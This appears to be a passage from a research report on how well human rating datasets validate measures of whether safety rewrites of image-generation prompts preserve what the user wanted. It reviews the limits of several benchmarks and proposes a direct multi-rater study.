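None of the human image ratings in these comparisons were collected to test whether a safety rewrite preserved what the user wanted. Lin and colleagues excluded toxic prompts from GenAI-Bench and removed sexual and other unsafe content from Pick-a-Pic before using it. These exclusions are reasonable for a general benchmark, but they mean that high agreement with people on these sets is little evidence of agreement on requests that a safety system would change.

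The question Hu and colleagues asked their raters, "Does the image match the text?", also differs from the one in this report. For an unsafe request, even a measure that predicted those ratings perfectly would have the same flaw as closeness to the original prompt.

The closest human evidence on rewriting comes from text. The raters in *D-Judge* judged only whether a rewritten answer gave the same amount of actionable information as the original, which is just part of what a user might have wanted. The experts in the cultural editing study judged pictures, but the edits were unrelated to safety.

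A direct study would show raters the original request and the new picture, and ask separately whether the acceptable parts survived and whether the unsafe part is gone. Each picture would need several raters, because pairs of annotators in the GenEval study agreed only 88% of the time even on simple matters such as the number and color of objects, and people will probably disagree more about which parts of a risky request were acceptable.
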